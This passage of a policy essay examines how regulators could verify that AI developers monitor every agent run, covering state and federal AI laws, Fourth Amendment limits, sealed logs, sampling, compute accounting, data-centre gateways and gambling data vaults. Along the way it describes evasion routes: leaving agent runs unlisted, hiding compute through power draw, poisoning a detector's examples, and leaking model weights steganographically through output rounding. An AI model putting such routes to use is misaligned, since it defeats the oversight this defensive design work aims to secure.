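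New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the state later amended it to match California's law more closely. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, far less than California usually allows. The Act places a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers and has long experience of examining companies' records. However, the Act relies mainly on what developers disclose.

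Illinois's SB 315 is distinctive in requiring an annual audit. An auditor can check a company's description of its monitoring against the logs, which a California official reading a quarterly summary cannot do. The audits also recur without the state having to demand each one. Their main weakness is the long gap between them. If a company's monitor failed for a week in February and the auditor arrived in December, the relevant transcripts might be gone. If a node had received a commitment to each day's log, the auditor could at least check whether the surviving records were the originals.

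State reports and EU requests would therefore work better together. A routine report can alert a supervisor to a problem it had not thought to ask about, and the supervisor can then use a compulsory request to obtain the evidence. No jurisdiction yet combines frequent reports with an automatic right to see the records behind them.

### Federal proposals and demands

Of the proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the government the deepest access. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and, on request, supply material that could include code, training data, model weights and details of the architecture and training. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million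 a day.

On paper, the bill goes further than the EU's rules in one respect, because a company could not deploy its model without taking part. Participation would be ongoing, but access to any particular material would still start with a request. The bill explicitly mentions training data, whereas Article 2 of the EU regulation focuses on the model, its code and its infrastructure. To get training data, the Commission would have to make an information request or argue that it needed the data for an evaluation.

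Anthropic has circulated a more cautious draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that outside evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A node's finding that a company had left some agent runs unmonitored would rarely meet that standard by itself. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

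These proposals will lapse if they have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress where the Democrats control both chambers.

Federal officials already have some power to demand documents. According to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, seeking documents about safety incidents. These demands work much like subpoenas, and the access they give is entirely request-based. The agency decides what it suspects, lists the documents it wants and waits for the company to produce them.

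### Would a permanent feed be constitutional in the US?

If Congress or a state ordered AI developers to send their records to a node every day, the order would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. No court appears to have ruled on a permanent feed from an AI company, but earlier cases about inspections and data sharing suggest which designs courts would uphold.

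In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business could refuse to let a federal safety inspector into its working areas without a warrant. A federal law authorised such inspections, and the inspector had no complaint about the business. To get a warrant, an inspector did not need the kind of suspicion that police need in a criminal case. It was enough to show that the business had been selected under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria.

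This is encouraging for routine AI supervision, since a regulator would not need to suspect a particular developer of wrongdoing. But a pull system that lets officials browse a company's servers whenever they like could raise the Court's concern that inspectors in the field had almost unlimited discretion over whom to search and when. A node that fetched the same defined records from every covered developer on the same schedule would leave officials much less discretion.

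The Court dealt with records more directly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record information about their guests and show the records to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because owners could not get a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they complied. It left the duty to keep records in place. The remedy was fairly modest, since the police could still issue an administrative subpoena without showing probable cause, and the hotel could ask a judge to quash it.

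A regulator might try to avoid this requirement by arguing that AI is a "closely regulated" industry, in which inspectors sometimes need no warrant. When it decided *Patel*, the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare. AI developers whose agents have broken into other companies would find it harder to argue that their business poses no such risk.

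They could point out instead that AI has no long history of close regulation. The Supreme Court weakened this objection in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, when it observed that if history were the only test, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify for the exception. Still, the handful of recent state reporting laws on AI is far less detailed than mine regulation. A legislature would be unwise to rely on this exception for a node, and even if the exception applied, the legislature would have to write precise limits into the inspection scheme.

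With a feed, the company sends the records itself, and the law has generally allowed compulsory reports more readily than inspections. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order for companies to report how they were complying with an earlier ruling, even though the agency had no particular evidence that they were breaking it. The demand had to be within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and relevant. A weekly statement that a company had monitored every agent run, with the list of runs attached, could probably meet that test.

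A larger data feed could fail the legal test. In 2018, New York City passed a law to help it find illegal short-term rentals. The law required rental platforms to give the city monthly data on every listing there, including hosts' names and addresses. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. He found that the platforms had their own interest in keeping the records private, partly because customer data is commercially valuable. He also found that the city was likely to lose because it demanded so much information without suspecting particular hosts or offering any other tailored justification.

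This is the most awkward precedent for a verifier node. The New York law required businesses to send private records to a regulator on a permanent schedule, and the scale of that demand made it objectionable. An order to send the regulator transcripts of every agent run would be larger still. But the ruling was preliminary and came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind judges elsewhere. The parties settled in 2020, and the city accepted quarterly reports on a more limited set of listings, which suggests that a narrower feed is possible.

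Los Angeles had more success with electric scooters. To get a permit, scooter companies had to send the city location data, some of it in real time, through an API. A rider sued, and in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled against him because riders knowingly share a scooter's location with the company that rents it to them, and because the city did not receive their names.

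The scooter case gives AI regulators only limited support, even though the scooter system looks a lot like a node's data channel. The court had to decide whether the city had violated a rider's rights, not what a scooter company could refuse to hand over. AI transcripts can also reveal far more than a scooter's route. People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and removing their names would often fail to hide who they are. A separate federal law restricts when communications providers may give the contents of customers' messages to the government, but how far it covers chatbots is unsettled.

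Together, the cases favour a feed with two levels. Every day, the company would send a short, fixed set of compliance records, such as the list of agent runs and the monitor's version number, along with a cryptographic commitment to the full log. The commitment would reveal almost nothing about the transcripts, so it is hard to liken to New York's demand for every host's details. The statute would specify the records and let the company challenge the requirement before a judge. If the node returned a fail or a query, the regulator could subpoena the relevant transcripts, and the company could contest that too.

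The EU could use a similar arrangement, with Articles 91 and 92 supplying the second level, but it would need a law to create the first. The drawback of this arrangement is that a company could delay the regulator for weeks by contesting every subpoena while an unmonitored agent kept running, so the statute would need an emergency procedure. *Patel* offers a small model for one, since the Court suggested that an officer who feared a hotel would tamper with its register could guard it until the hearing. The commitment would provide much of that protection for AI logs, but the statute would still have to forbid the company to delete them.

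## How records are sealed and tested for gaps

In a two-level feed, the supervisor receives a few hashes a day and opens transcripts only when it has a reason to. Those hashes must commit the firm to the content of every record and let the supervisor check any one record with little computation. Suppose the firm ran 1,048,576 agents last week and claims that a monitor read every run. Methods for sealing the list of runs are well established. Detecting a run that the firm left off the list is much harder and requires a measurement the firm does not control.

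### From a chain to a tree

The simplest seal is a hash chain. The firm starts from a fixed value, such as a string of zeros. It joins the first run's record to this value and hashes the two together, then joins the second record to the resulting hash and hashes again, and continues to the last run. Kao defines each step as

ℓ(j) = H( ℓ(j−1) ‖ e(j) )

where e(j) is the record of run j, H is the hash function, ℓ(j) is the hash after j runs, and ‖ means that one string follows the other. The last hash depends on every record and on their order. If the firm alters run 500,000, the hash at that step changes, and so does every hash after it. To get back to the original last hash, the firm would need two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for a modern hash function.

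A chain is slow for spot checks. To confirm that run 500,000 belongs to it, the supervisor would need the hash just before that run and the records of all 548,576 runs after it. A Merkle tree avoids most of this work:

1. The firm hashes each run's record separately, which gives 1,048,576 hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288.
3. It repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. This takes 20 rounds because 1,048,576 is 2 to the power of 20.
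4. It sends the node the root and the number of runs.

To prove that a run is in the sealed set, the firm hands over the run's record and 20 hashes, one from each round of pairing. The supervisor hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the 20, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result equals the root the supervisor already holds, the run was in the set. At 32 bytes each, the 20 hashes total 640 bytes. A set with twice as many runs would need only one more hash.

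Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on trees like this. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies a short proof that a newer tree contains an older one unchanged. If the firm adds another 1,048,576 runs this week, the proof needs only one extra hash, because last week's root covers exactly the left half of the new tree. For other splits between old and new runs, a log of the same total length needs at most 22 hashes. The node can therefore check at every update that the firm has only added to its log.

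### What each record has to contain

A seal protects only the information the firm includes in the sealed record. Kao's constant-size evidence structures give every event a fixed number of fields. Each field is a hash of one aspect of the event, such as its inputs, its outputs, the model version or the policy in force, and the firm signs the whole set. Based on his company's deployments, Kao reports that 8 to 12 fields are often enough for clinical and pharmaceutical work. With 12 fields of 32 bytes, a run's record takes up 384 bytes plus a signature, however long the agent worked. An outsider who sees the stored records therefore learns nothing from their length, whereas longer entries in a hospital's ordinary logs might reveal which patients had scans.

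Speed should not be an obstacle. Kao's prototype produced about 35,000 records a second on one processor core, so producing the records for a week of 1,048,576 runs would take about 30 seconds. Kao used synthetic events, and hashing long transcripts would add to that time.

The choice of fields matters more. Kao's security proof assumes that any two different events differ in at least one field. If no field covers the monitor's output, the firm could produce that output after an inspector asked for it, without breaking the seal. For the monitoring claim, the fields should cover at least the transcript, the monitor's version and output, the time of each, and any helper agents the run launched.

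Some fields also need protection against guessing. A field whose only possible values are "monitored" and "not monitored" has two possible hashes, and anyone can compute both and see which one matches. Designers usually prevent this by adding a secret random number to the content before hashing it and revealing that number when the record is opened. Kao leaves such choices to the designer and warns that poor ones could undermine privacy.

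### Lodging the root outside the firm

Kao also proves a property he calls non-equivocation, meaning that two different lists cannot share the same last hash. This is weaker than the name suggests, because a firm could still keep two lists with different hashes and show one to the regulator and the other to an auditor. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can do this, and their specification does not include a remedy. The firm could submit each root to both the node and an outside service, which would then compare what they received.

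The firm should also have to send the root to the regulator by a fixed deadline. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume that a log's keeper may turn dishonest at an unknown time, and they aim to make tampering with events logged before then detectable. A regulator gets this protection only once the root has left the firm. If the deadline is midnight and an agent breaks into another company at nine in the morning, the firm has 15 hours to remove the agent's run from its list. An hourly deadline would leave it less than an hour. With no deadline, the firm could hold back the root until it had finished editing.

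Kao suggests submitting a hash for every event in high-stakes work and batching routine events, which he says cuts the cost by a factor of 10 to 100. Much of that cost comes from using public ledgers. A node could accept a 32-byte root hash every hour for almost nothing, and it could report a missed deadline without interpreting the records. Denmark's gambling regulator already collects a comparable seal on operators' data.

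### Drawing the sample

Crosby and Wallach stress that a tamper-evident log also needs auditors who challenge it. The supervisor can do this without opening the whole list. Suppose that 1% of the listed runs, about 10,486, were unmonitored. A run drawn at random then has a 99% chance of being fine, and the chance that 300 of them are all fine is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A sample of 300 therefore finds at least one unmonitored run with probability 1 − 0.99^300, about 95%. In general, if a share p of the runs is faulty and the supervisor draws k of them, the probability of finding at least one is

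1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula does not include the length of the list, so 300 draws would work as well for a billion runs as for a million. The proofs that the 300 runs belong to the sealed set total 192,000 bytes, although the transcripts could be far larger.

| Share of listed runs unmonitored | Number of such runs | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 104,858 | 29 |
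| 1% | about 10,486 | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 1,049 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 105 | 29,956 |

The required sample grows quickly as the fault becomes rarer. If only one run was unmonitored, the supervisor would have to check about 95% of the listed runs to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore better at detecting repeated failures than isolated ones. If a sample of 300 runs contains no unmonitored ones, that is decent evidence that the firm monitors at least 99% of its listed runs, but it does not establish the firm's claim of 100%.

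The formula also assumes that an inspector who opens an unmonitored run will recognise it. If inspectors recognised only half of these runs, the chance of success with 300 draws would fall from 95% to about 78%. When estimating the failure rate, the supervisor should count any run that the firm cannot open as faulty, so that the firm gains nothing by losing records.

The supervisor must draw the sample after it receives the root. If the firm learned on Friday which 300 runs the supervisor would inspect, it could run the monitor on only those runs and seal the list on Sunday. Once the firm has sealed the list, each record either contains the hash of the monitor's output or shows that there was none, and running the monitor later cannot change that.

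A firm might worry that the supervisor would pick commercially sensitive runs and call the choice random. A coin-flip protocol that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe for another purpose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would help here. Each side commits to a random number, both then reveal their numbers, and a fixed rule combines the two, so neither side can steer the result after seeing the other's number. This would also suit American courts' preference for neutral criteria. The protocol does not hide the contents of the 300 transcripts. To hide them, the firm would need something like trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs.

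### Runs that are not on the list

These tests cover only the list the firm sealed. A run that is not on the list has no number to draw, so even a very large sample cannot select it. The supervisor needs completeness, meaning that no record that should exist is missing, and by Zhao's argument about the unrecorded run, the firm's own records cannot establish this.

Certificate Transparency addresses this problem with signed timestamps. A log returns one when it accepts a certificate, and browsers can refuse any certificate without one, so a certificate left out of the logs won't work in those browsers. An AI firm could similarly make its computers refuse to start an agent without a receipt from the node. But the firm controls those computers and could switch the refusal off, whereas a company that issues certificates doesn't control the browsers that check them.

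The tree also preserves false entries, such as a note that version 3 of the monitor read a transcript when no monitor did. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, tries to make such entries harder to produce by requiring signatures from several independent sources. Before an agent can release new software, for example, separate services for testing, code review and security scanning must each sign a statement tied to that release. The system can check who signed but not whether the statement is true, and Salfeld-Nebgen treats the signers' independence as a basic assumption. That assumption is weak inside a single company, as with Zhao's mail gateway.

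The supervisor therefore needs to compare the list with something physical. Running an AI model takes chips, time and electricity, and its results usually have to travel over a wire.

### Counting the computation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Compute accounting addresses the second task. The verifier measures how much computation the firm's chips did, subtracts the amount the declared work should have needed, and examines the remainder.

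Suppose the firm's agents run on 1,000 chips, which provide 168,000 chip-hours a week. If the 1,048,576 listed runs account for 160,000 of those hours, 8,000 are unexplained, or nearly 5%. Idle chips and crashed jobs might be the reason. But the average listed run used about nine minutes of chip time, so the unexplained hours would also be enough for about 52,000 unlisted runs of average length.

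If the firm rents its chips, the cloud provider can supply the total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of providers' allocation logs, billing records and usage data, and gives this formula for each customer:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Providers would probably need to share information, because a customer could split its work among several of them. For firms that own their chips, Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters in tamper-evident packaging on each server's power supply.

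Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, is hard to estimate. Baker and colleagues put its range at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. A declared training run of 10^25 operations, on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, needs about 5.6 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation and about 6.9 million at 40%. If the verifier assumes 40%, a firm that achieves 50% could hide up to 1.4 million chip-hours of undeclared work. If the verifier assumes 50%, an honest firm that managed only 40% would be unable to account for 1.4 million chip-hours it used on the declared run.

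Chips also repeat some calculations during training, because recalculating an intermediate result can be more efficient than storing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of an operator that declares 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, with the difference due entirely to recalculation. Simply comparing the two figures would make this look like a large hidden project.

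Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do the accounting:

- **Chip-hours:** count the hours the chips were active, and assume that the declared work ran efficiently.
- **Operations:** estimate the total number of operations from measurements such as power draw, and limit how much recalculation the firm may claim.
- **Physical signatures:** record how power draw or data traffic varies over time, and count only the hours whose pattern fits the declared work.

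Later experiments have tested using power for the last two, and energy looks like a weak basis for estimating operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending on the number format and the values. A cheating operator can do its declared work with values that need little energy and use the energy saved for something else. In one matched pair of runs that drew the same total energy, the hidden work amounted to 41% of what the chip could have done at full capacity. Their worst-case bound was 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. With all the extra conditions they considered, the bound fell to about 6%, but those conditions included observing the chip's clock speed in a way that no verifier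 yet can.

Signatures did much better in a small test. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He gave a detector examples of only the declared work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle), and it flagged any five-second window that looked different. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among text generation, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The model was tiny by current standards, at 168 million parameters, and nobody adapted the hidden training to fool the detector.

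A dishonest operator could do more damage by adding training to the examples while the verifier was recording them. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of permitted work that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-disguised training run completely and gave no extra alarms that might have warned the verifier. He recommends that verifiers witness the recording and regularly test the detector with hidden work of their own. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, so a node should treat it as a query. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation.

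Signatures would help a regulator catch a firm that trains a model on chips it has declared for agents. They would be much less useful for finding an unlisted agent, which generates text the same way listed agents do and so would look like declared work. Baker and colleagues designed compute accounting for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they say such methods suit cases where a small undeclared share is tolerable. A single agent can do serious harm with far less computing power than those projects use.

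### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues start from the wires. They propose a gateway device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The device hashes all the content that enters or leaves, in fixed-size groups of data packets.
2. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter gives the firm a copy of that signal, so the firm can confirm that nothing else leaks out.
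3. The firm stores the original content.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the firm must produce the prompts and outputs behind it.
5. A secure facility, which keeps the content from the verifier, runs the same prompts through the model again and checks that the result matches the hash.

The supervisor now samples from everything that crossed the boundary, so the sample can include traffic from an unlisted run that sent or received anything. The firm would have to explain that traffic or admit that it cannot. The same formula applies, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges would detect misreporting of 0.1% of the records with 96% probability.

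The number of packets hashed together is a compromise. If the device hashed every packet separately, a cluster of 100,000 chips could produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year. If it made one hash a month, the verifier would have to repeat a month's computation to check it. Very small groups are also insecure, because a packet that carries one word fragment has only about 200,000 likely contents, and a curious verifier could hash them all to find the match. Groups of 100 packets would prevent this. In the most wasteful case, the firm would need to store 1,260 petabytes of content a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size.

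A firm could also try to hide messages in innocent-looking traffic, for example in the timing of packets or in optional header fields. The device would therefore overwrite those fields and release packets on a fixed schedule. Messages hidden in the model's output are harder to remove. Rounding differs slightly between runs, so a verifier that repeats a computation has to tolerate small deviations, and a firm could use that tolerance to carry about 0.1 bits of secret information per token (a word or part of one). A fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model secretly in under three days. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable could close most of this gap, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released some.

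Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/8,000 of the traffic they estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips. They point out that the components already exist. Stock exchanges use similar taps to timestamp trades, and other researchers have built hardware that rewrites traffic at 100 gigabits a second. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. This seems plausible for the electronics, but the design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway, which somebody would have to enforce with physical monitoring.

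Even a perfect gateway would miss work that stays inside the data centre, because it records only the results that leave. If an agent launched helpers on neighbouring machines, the gateway would not record the messages between them. If the helpers' work affected only systems in the same building, the gateway might record nothing about them at all. Cankaya and colleagues suggest more taps on the internal network, but Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all communication between chips would mean redesigning or modifying some of the most advanced networking hardware.

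A national regulator could start with existing records. It could require the firm to seal its list of runs every hour, obtain chip-hours from the cloud provider, and investigate any week in which the two differ by more than usual. That would make a large unlisted project difficult to hide, but a single unlisted agent could still go unnoticed because its computing use could fall within the usual difference. A whistleblower programme, the least technical of Baker and colleagues' proposals, may be the most useful in that case, because an employee who knows about the agent can report it however little computing power it used. The programme's success depends on how many people know about the agent and how loyal they are to the firm.

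## How gambling regulators read operators' data vaults

Comparing a firm's records with an outside measurement is easier when the records are already in a known place and format. Gambling regulators in Denmark, the Netherlands and France have arranged this for online betting. Each operator must keep a data vault, where it stores records in a format the regulator sets. The regulator has standing access to the vault and can retrieve records without the operator's help. Unlike the Boston Fed's supervisory node, these vaults are in daily use.

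### One bet in the Danish system

Suppose a customer stakes 100 kroner on a football match, at odds that would pay 250 kroner. The operator describes the bet in Standard Records, files whose fields and layout the regulator has set. The Danish Ministry of Taxation's *Instructions for technical requirements* (2012) lists 18 types of record. This bet needs two, one for the stake and one for the settlement. Both carry the same transaction number, so the regulator can match the stake with what the customer won or lost.

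The operator saves the stake record in SAFE, its data store for the regulator. Each bet must reach SAFE within five minutes of being placed, under requirements that the Danish Gambling Authority drew up in May 2024. The regulator has no access to the operator's working database and collects the records from SAFE as zip files.

A record in the operator's own store would prove little if the operator could edit it a month later. The Tamper Token is meant to expose such edits. It is a hash chain, but the regulator supplies the starting value:

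1. The operator requests a token from the regulator's server. It receives an identification number, a start key and a planned closing time 24 hours later.
2. When the first file of records is ready, the operator uses the start key to compute a message authentication code (MAC), which is a hash that depends on a key as well as on the file.
3. That MAC becomes the key for the next file, and so on. The operator numbers the files 1, 2, 3 and upwards, and marks the last one E for "end".
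4. The operator fetches a new token so that recording can continue, then closes the old one by sending its last MAC to the regulator.
5. The regulator takes the zip file, recomputes the chain from the same start key and compares the result with the MAC it received.

Each step of the chain is

MAC(i) = HMAC-SHA256( MAC(i−1), file(i) )

where HMAC-SHA256 is a standard way to compute a hash with a key, and MAC(0) is the start key. If the operator later changes the stake from 100 kroner to 10, the final MAC no longer matches the regulator's copy.

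The seal takes effect only when the token closes. Until then the operator knows the start key and holds all the files, so it could edit one and recompute the chain. The five-minute rule therefore sets when a record must exist, but the record may not become fixed until a day later. The delay could be longer when Denmark changed its record format in June 2012, because operators could keep tokens from 31 May open until 8 June. SKAT's *Instructions for technical requirements for casinos* (2012), the tax administration's version for gaming machines, notes that the regulator usually fetches a zip file shortly after the token closes. The regulator would therefore not normally have an earlier copy to compare.

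An AI regulator could close this gap by having the firm send each MAC as soon as it is computed. At one file every five minutes, the MACs would total about nine kilobytes a day.

### Daily totals and corrections

By 04:00 UTC on Sunday, the operator must also put Saturday's End of Day report in SAFE. For each currency and most kinds of game, the report gives the number of bets, the total staked, the winnings and the operator's commission. The regulator can add up the individual records and check whether they match the report.

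Suppose the operator took 10,000 bets worth 1,000,000 kroner on Saturday and cancelled 20 of Friday's bets, worth 2,000 kroner. Its report should show 9,980 bets and 998,000 kroner. If a file with 500 of Saturday's bets never reached SAFE, the regulator's own count would be 9,480. The comparison would reveal the lost file, but not a bet that the operator had left out of both the records and the total.

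Operators make mistakes, and the Danish rules let them correct a record without deleting it. The method depends on the mistake:

- To correct a stake, the operator sends the original record again with a cancellation mark, then files a new bet under a new number. If the cancellation shows a different amount from the original, the regulator uses the original.
- To correct a prize, the operator sends the difference. If it paid our customer 250 kroner because it had registered the wrong result, it files a second settlement of minus 250 kroner.
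- To replace a daily total, or the opening or closing record of a tournament, the operator has to give a reason, and both sides must approve the change manually.
- To repair a corrupt file, the operator packs the data again under a new token, reports the incident and leaves the faulty file in SAFE.

A cancellation on Sunday reduces Sunday's total, not Saturday's, so the operator does not have to change a figure the regulator may already have used. An AI firm that found a mistake in its monitoring log could follow the same rule. The node would then hold both the original entry and the correction, and an official could ask why a run first logged as unmonitored was later logged as monitored.

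Danish operators also have a reason to get the data right the first time. The Ministry of Taxation warned in 2012 that errors would count significantly when it assessed operators for licence renewal. The Danish Gambling Authority now requires operators to validate their data before reporting it, offers them a tool to do it, and warns that breaking the reporting rules is a criminal offence.

### The Dutch Controle Data Bank

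Each Dutch operator owns and runs its own data vault, called the Controle Data Bank (CDB). *Specifications for the remote gambling data safe (the CDB)* (2023), published by the Dutch gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, sets out the requirements. The operator may spread parts of the system across the European Economic Area, but the final store must be in the Netherlands and physically separate from the gambling system. Unless the data model sets another deadline, the operator extracts data as soon as its own system registers an event and places it in the final store within 30 minutes. The regulator's scripts then collect the files over SFTP, a common protocol for secure file transfer. Once a file is in the final store, neither the operator nor the regulator should be able to modify it.

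The gambling regulator and the tax authority each have separate access to a separate set of data, even where the two sets contain similar records. The tax authority has its own data model and decides how often to collect its data. An AI firm's vault could use the same arrangement to give a safety regulator the monitoring logs without giving them to a tax or competition authority.

The binding instruction that the Kansspelautoriteit (2023) issued to one operator, Holland Casino, lists what the law requires the vault to contain, including every payment into or out of a player's account, changes to the player's profile, and the reason for and timing of any intervention to prevent addiction. The intervention records are gambling's closest equivalent to a log of an AI firm's safeguards, and like such a log, they do not show whether an intervention worked.

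Pseudonyms replace players' names in the vault. The regulator has to request names, for example for a fraud investigation, and any other data outside the standard format. Its request must specify what data it needs, why, when the data will be shared and how long the regulator will keep the data. The operator has 72 hours to confirm receipt of the request and at most four weeks to deliver. This is a working example of a two-level feed. Four weeks would be far too long to wait after an AI agent had broken into another company, so an AI regulator would need a much shorter deadline for incidents.

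### Checking the vault itself

Before an operator can use its vault, it must map every field in the regulator's format to a field in its own systems and explain how it calculates any derived figure. The regulator has to approve this map. A similar map for AI would be valuable because a firm would have to name the system behind each entry. For a field called "monitored", for example, the firm would have to say whether the value came from the monitor's log or from the software that was supposed to start the monitor.

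The Dutch regulator then tests the connection and the data it receives. An independent assessor checks whether the operator built the rest of the vault correctly. The first assessment, done when the operator applies for a licence, is extensive, and the regulator expects later ones to consist of continuous validation. The operator must also review its own validation process at least twice a year.

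An operator must give five days' notice of planned maintenance, report a malfunction within 72 hours, and explain an emergency shutdown in writing within four weeks. During an outage, it must keep collecting data elsewhere and add them to the vault as soon as possible after the repair.

France also requires operators to keep a vault. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, they must archive all data on games and bets in real time, on hardware in France. The technical requirements of ARJEL, the country's first online gambling regulator, provided for collecting the data on site or remotely.

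Its successor, the Autorité nationale des jeux (ANJ), has kept developing the certification rules, most recently in its *Décision n° 2025-180* (2025). Within a year of getting its licence, an operator must submit a certificate showing that it meets all the technical requirements. According to the ANJ, the operator chooses an independent certifier from the regulator's list and pays for the work. Under the ANJ's list of requirements, the certifier examines documents on the capture software and the hosting of the archive, as well as a separate security certificate for the vault.

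Examining the capture software would be particularly important for AI, because if the software didn't record helper agents, the vault would hold no data on them.

### Holland Casino's two years of bad data

State-owned Holland Casino began offering online games on 1 October 2021, and by December the regulator was complaining about its data vault. The company had filed incorrect data on players' limits. Whenever a player's details changed, it also sent that player's entire history, which took the regulator longer to process. A subcontractor handled much of the work but told the regulator that it could not detect the faulty data because it could not see what Holland Casino had put in the vault.

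A new version of the data format made matters worse. The regulator described it as a fairly simple update, and most operators managed it without notable problems, but Holland Casino missed the July 2022 deadline. In a test that September, the company completed only 7 of 16 exercises. In October the regulator announced that it intended to suspend Holland Casino's licence, and the company failed a second test at the end of the year.

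The regulator nevertheless let Holland Casino proceed to a trial with production data in January 2023. The data failed on 6 of 8 points, and the company fixed only 6 of the 23 faults that the regulator reported during the trial. Incorrectly delivered files twice broke the chain of deliveries, so the regulator could not process any of the company's data for several days. The regulator decided against suspension because Holland Casino was willing to improve and a milder measure was available. In June it issued the binding instruction, which gave the company six weeks to comply.

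Holland Casino objected. The Kansspelautoriteit's *Besluit op bezwaar* (2023), which rejected the objection that December, goes through the faults one by one. Many of them concerned the meaning of the format:

- The data contained 1,382 cases in which a deposit and a withdrawal happened at the same moment. Holland Casino first explained that it had automatically returned money that came from other people's accounts. It later said that these were automatic payouts when a player's balance exceeded a limit. The regulator replied that the format defines a withdrawal as something the player does.
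- Holland Casino had labelled every bet "OTHER", although the format had categories for common bets such as the total number of goals. It said that the categories were unclear. The regulator disagreed and noted that the company used the same terms elsewhere.
- To correct one entry, the company replaced the whole batch, because its system could not do anything else. The regulator admitted that the format did not explicitly forbid this but considered it obvious that operators should not make unnecessary corrections. In October 2023, unnecessary replacements still made up 34% of the data.

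I think the regulator was right about withdrawals, but Holland Casino had a point about the batches. Software can't enforce a rule that is obvious only to the people who wrote it. The regulator could have written the limit into the format and had its software reject surplus replacements.

The regulator argued that the faults had partly stopped its supervision of Holland Casino. The company itself disclosed that it had offered prohibited bets from December 2022 to June 2023. The regulator would have struggled to find them by searching by bet type, because every bet was labelled "OTHER".

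The vault was faulty, but its data still revealed 31 players under 18. Holland Casino explained that they had signed up early and could not open an account until they were old enough, and it argued that registering a minor was not illegal. The regulator answered that the law prohibits registering minors. An operator that misread the law this way would probably not have mentioned these players in a report on its own compliance.

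This operator is only one case, and probably one of the worst, so it is weak evidence of how often vaults fail. But it shows that a good format and legal access are not enough. The regulator had both from the first day, and 26 months later it was still arguing with the company about what the entries meant.

### Why an agent run is harder to record than a bet

The customer who bet 100 kroner knows the odds and the result, and will complain if the prize does not arrive. If an operator kept a winning bet out of SAFE, that customer could still report it. When an AI company runs an agent on its own computers, or a safety test it would rather not disclose, there may be no outsider who knows about it. An AI vault therefore depends much more on outside records.

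A bet also has a standard form. Both sides agree on the stake and the odds in advance, and the match settles the result. Nothing comparable settles the result of a safety test. Two companies may both report that their models refuse 95% of dangerous requests and mean quite different things, because the figure depends on which requests the testers chose, how many times they tried each one, what tools the model had and who judged the answers.

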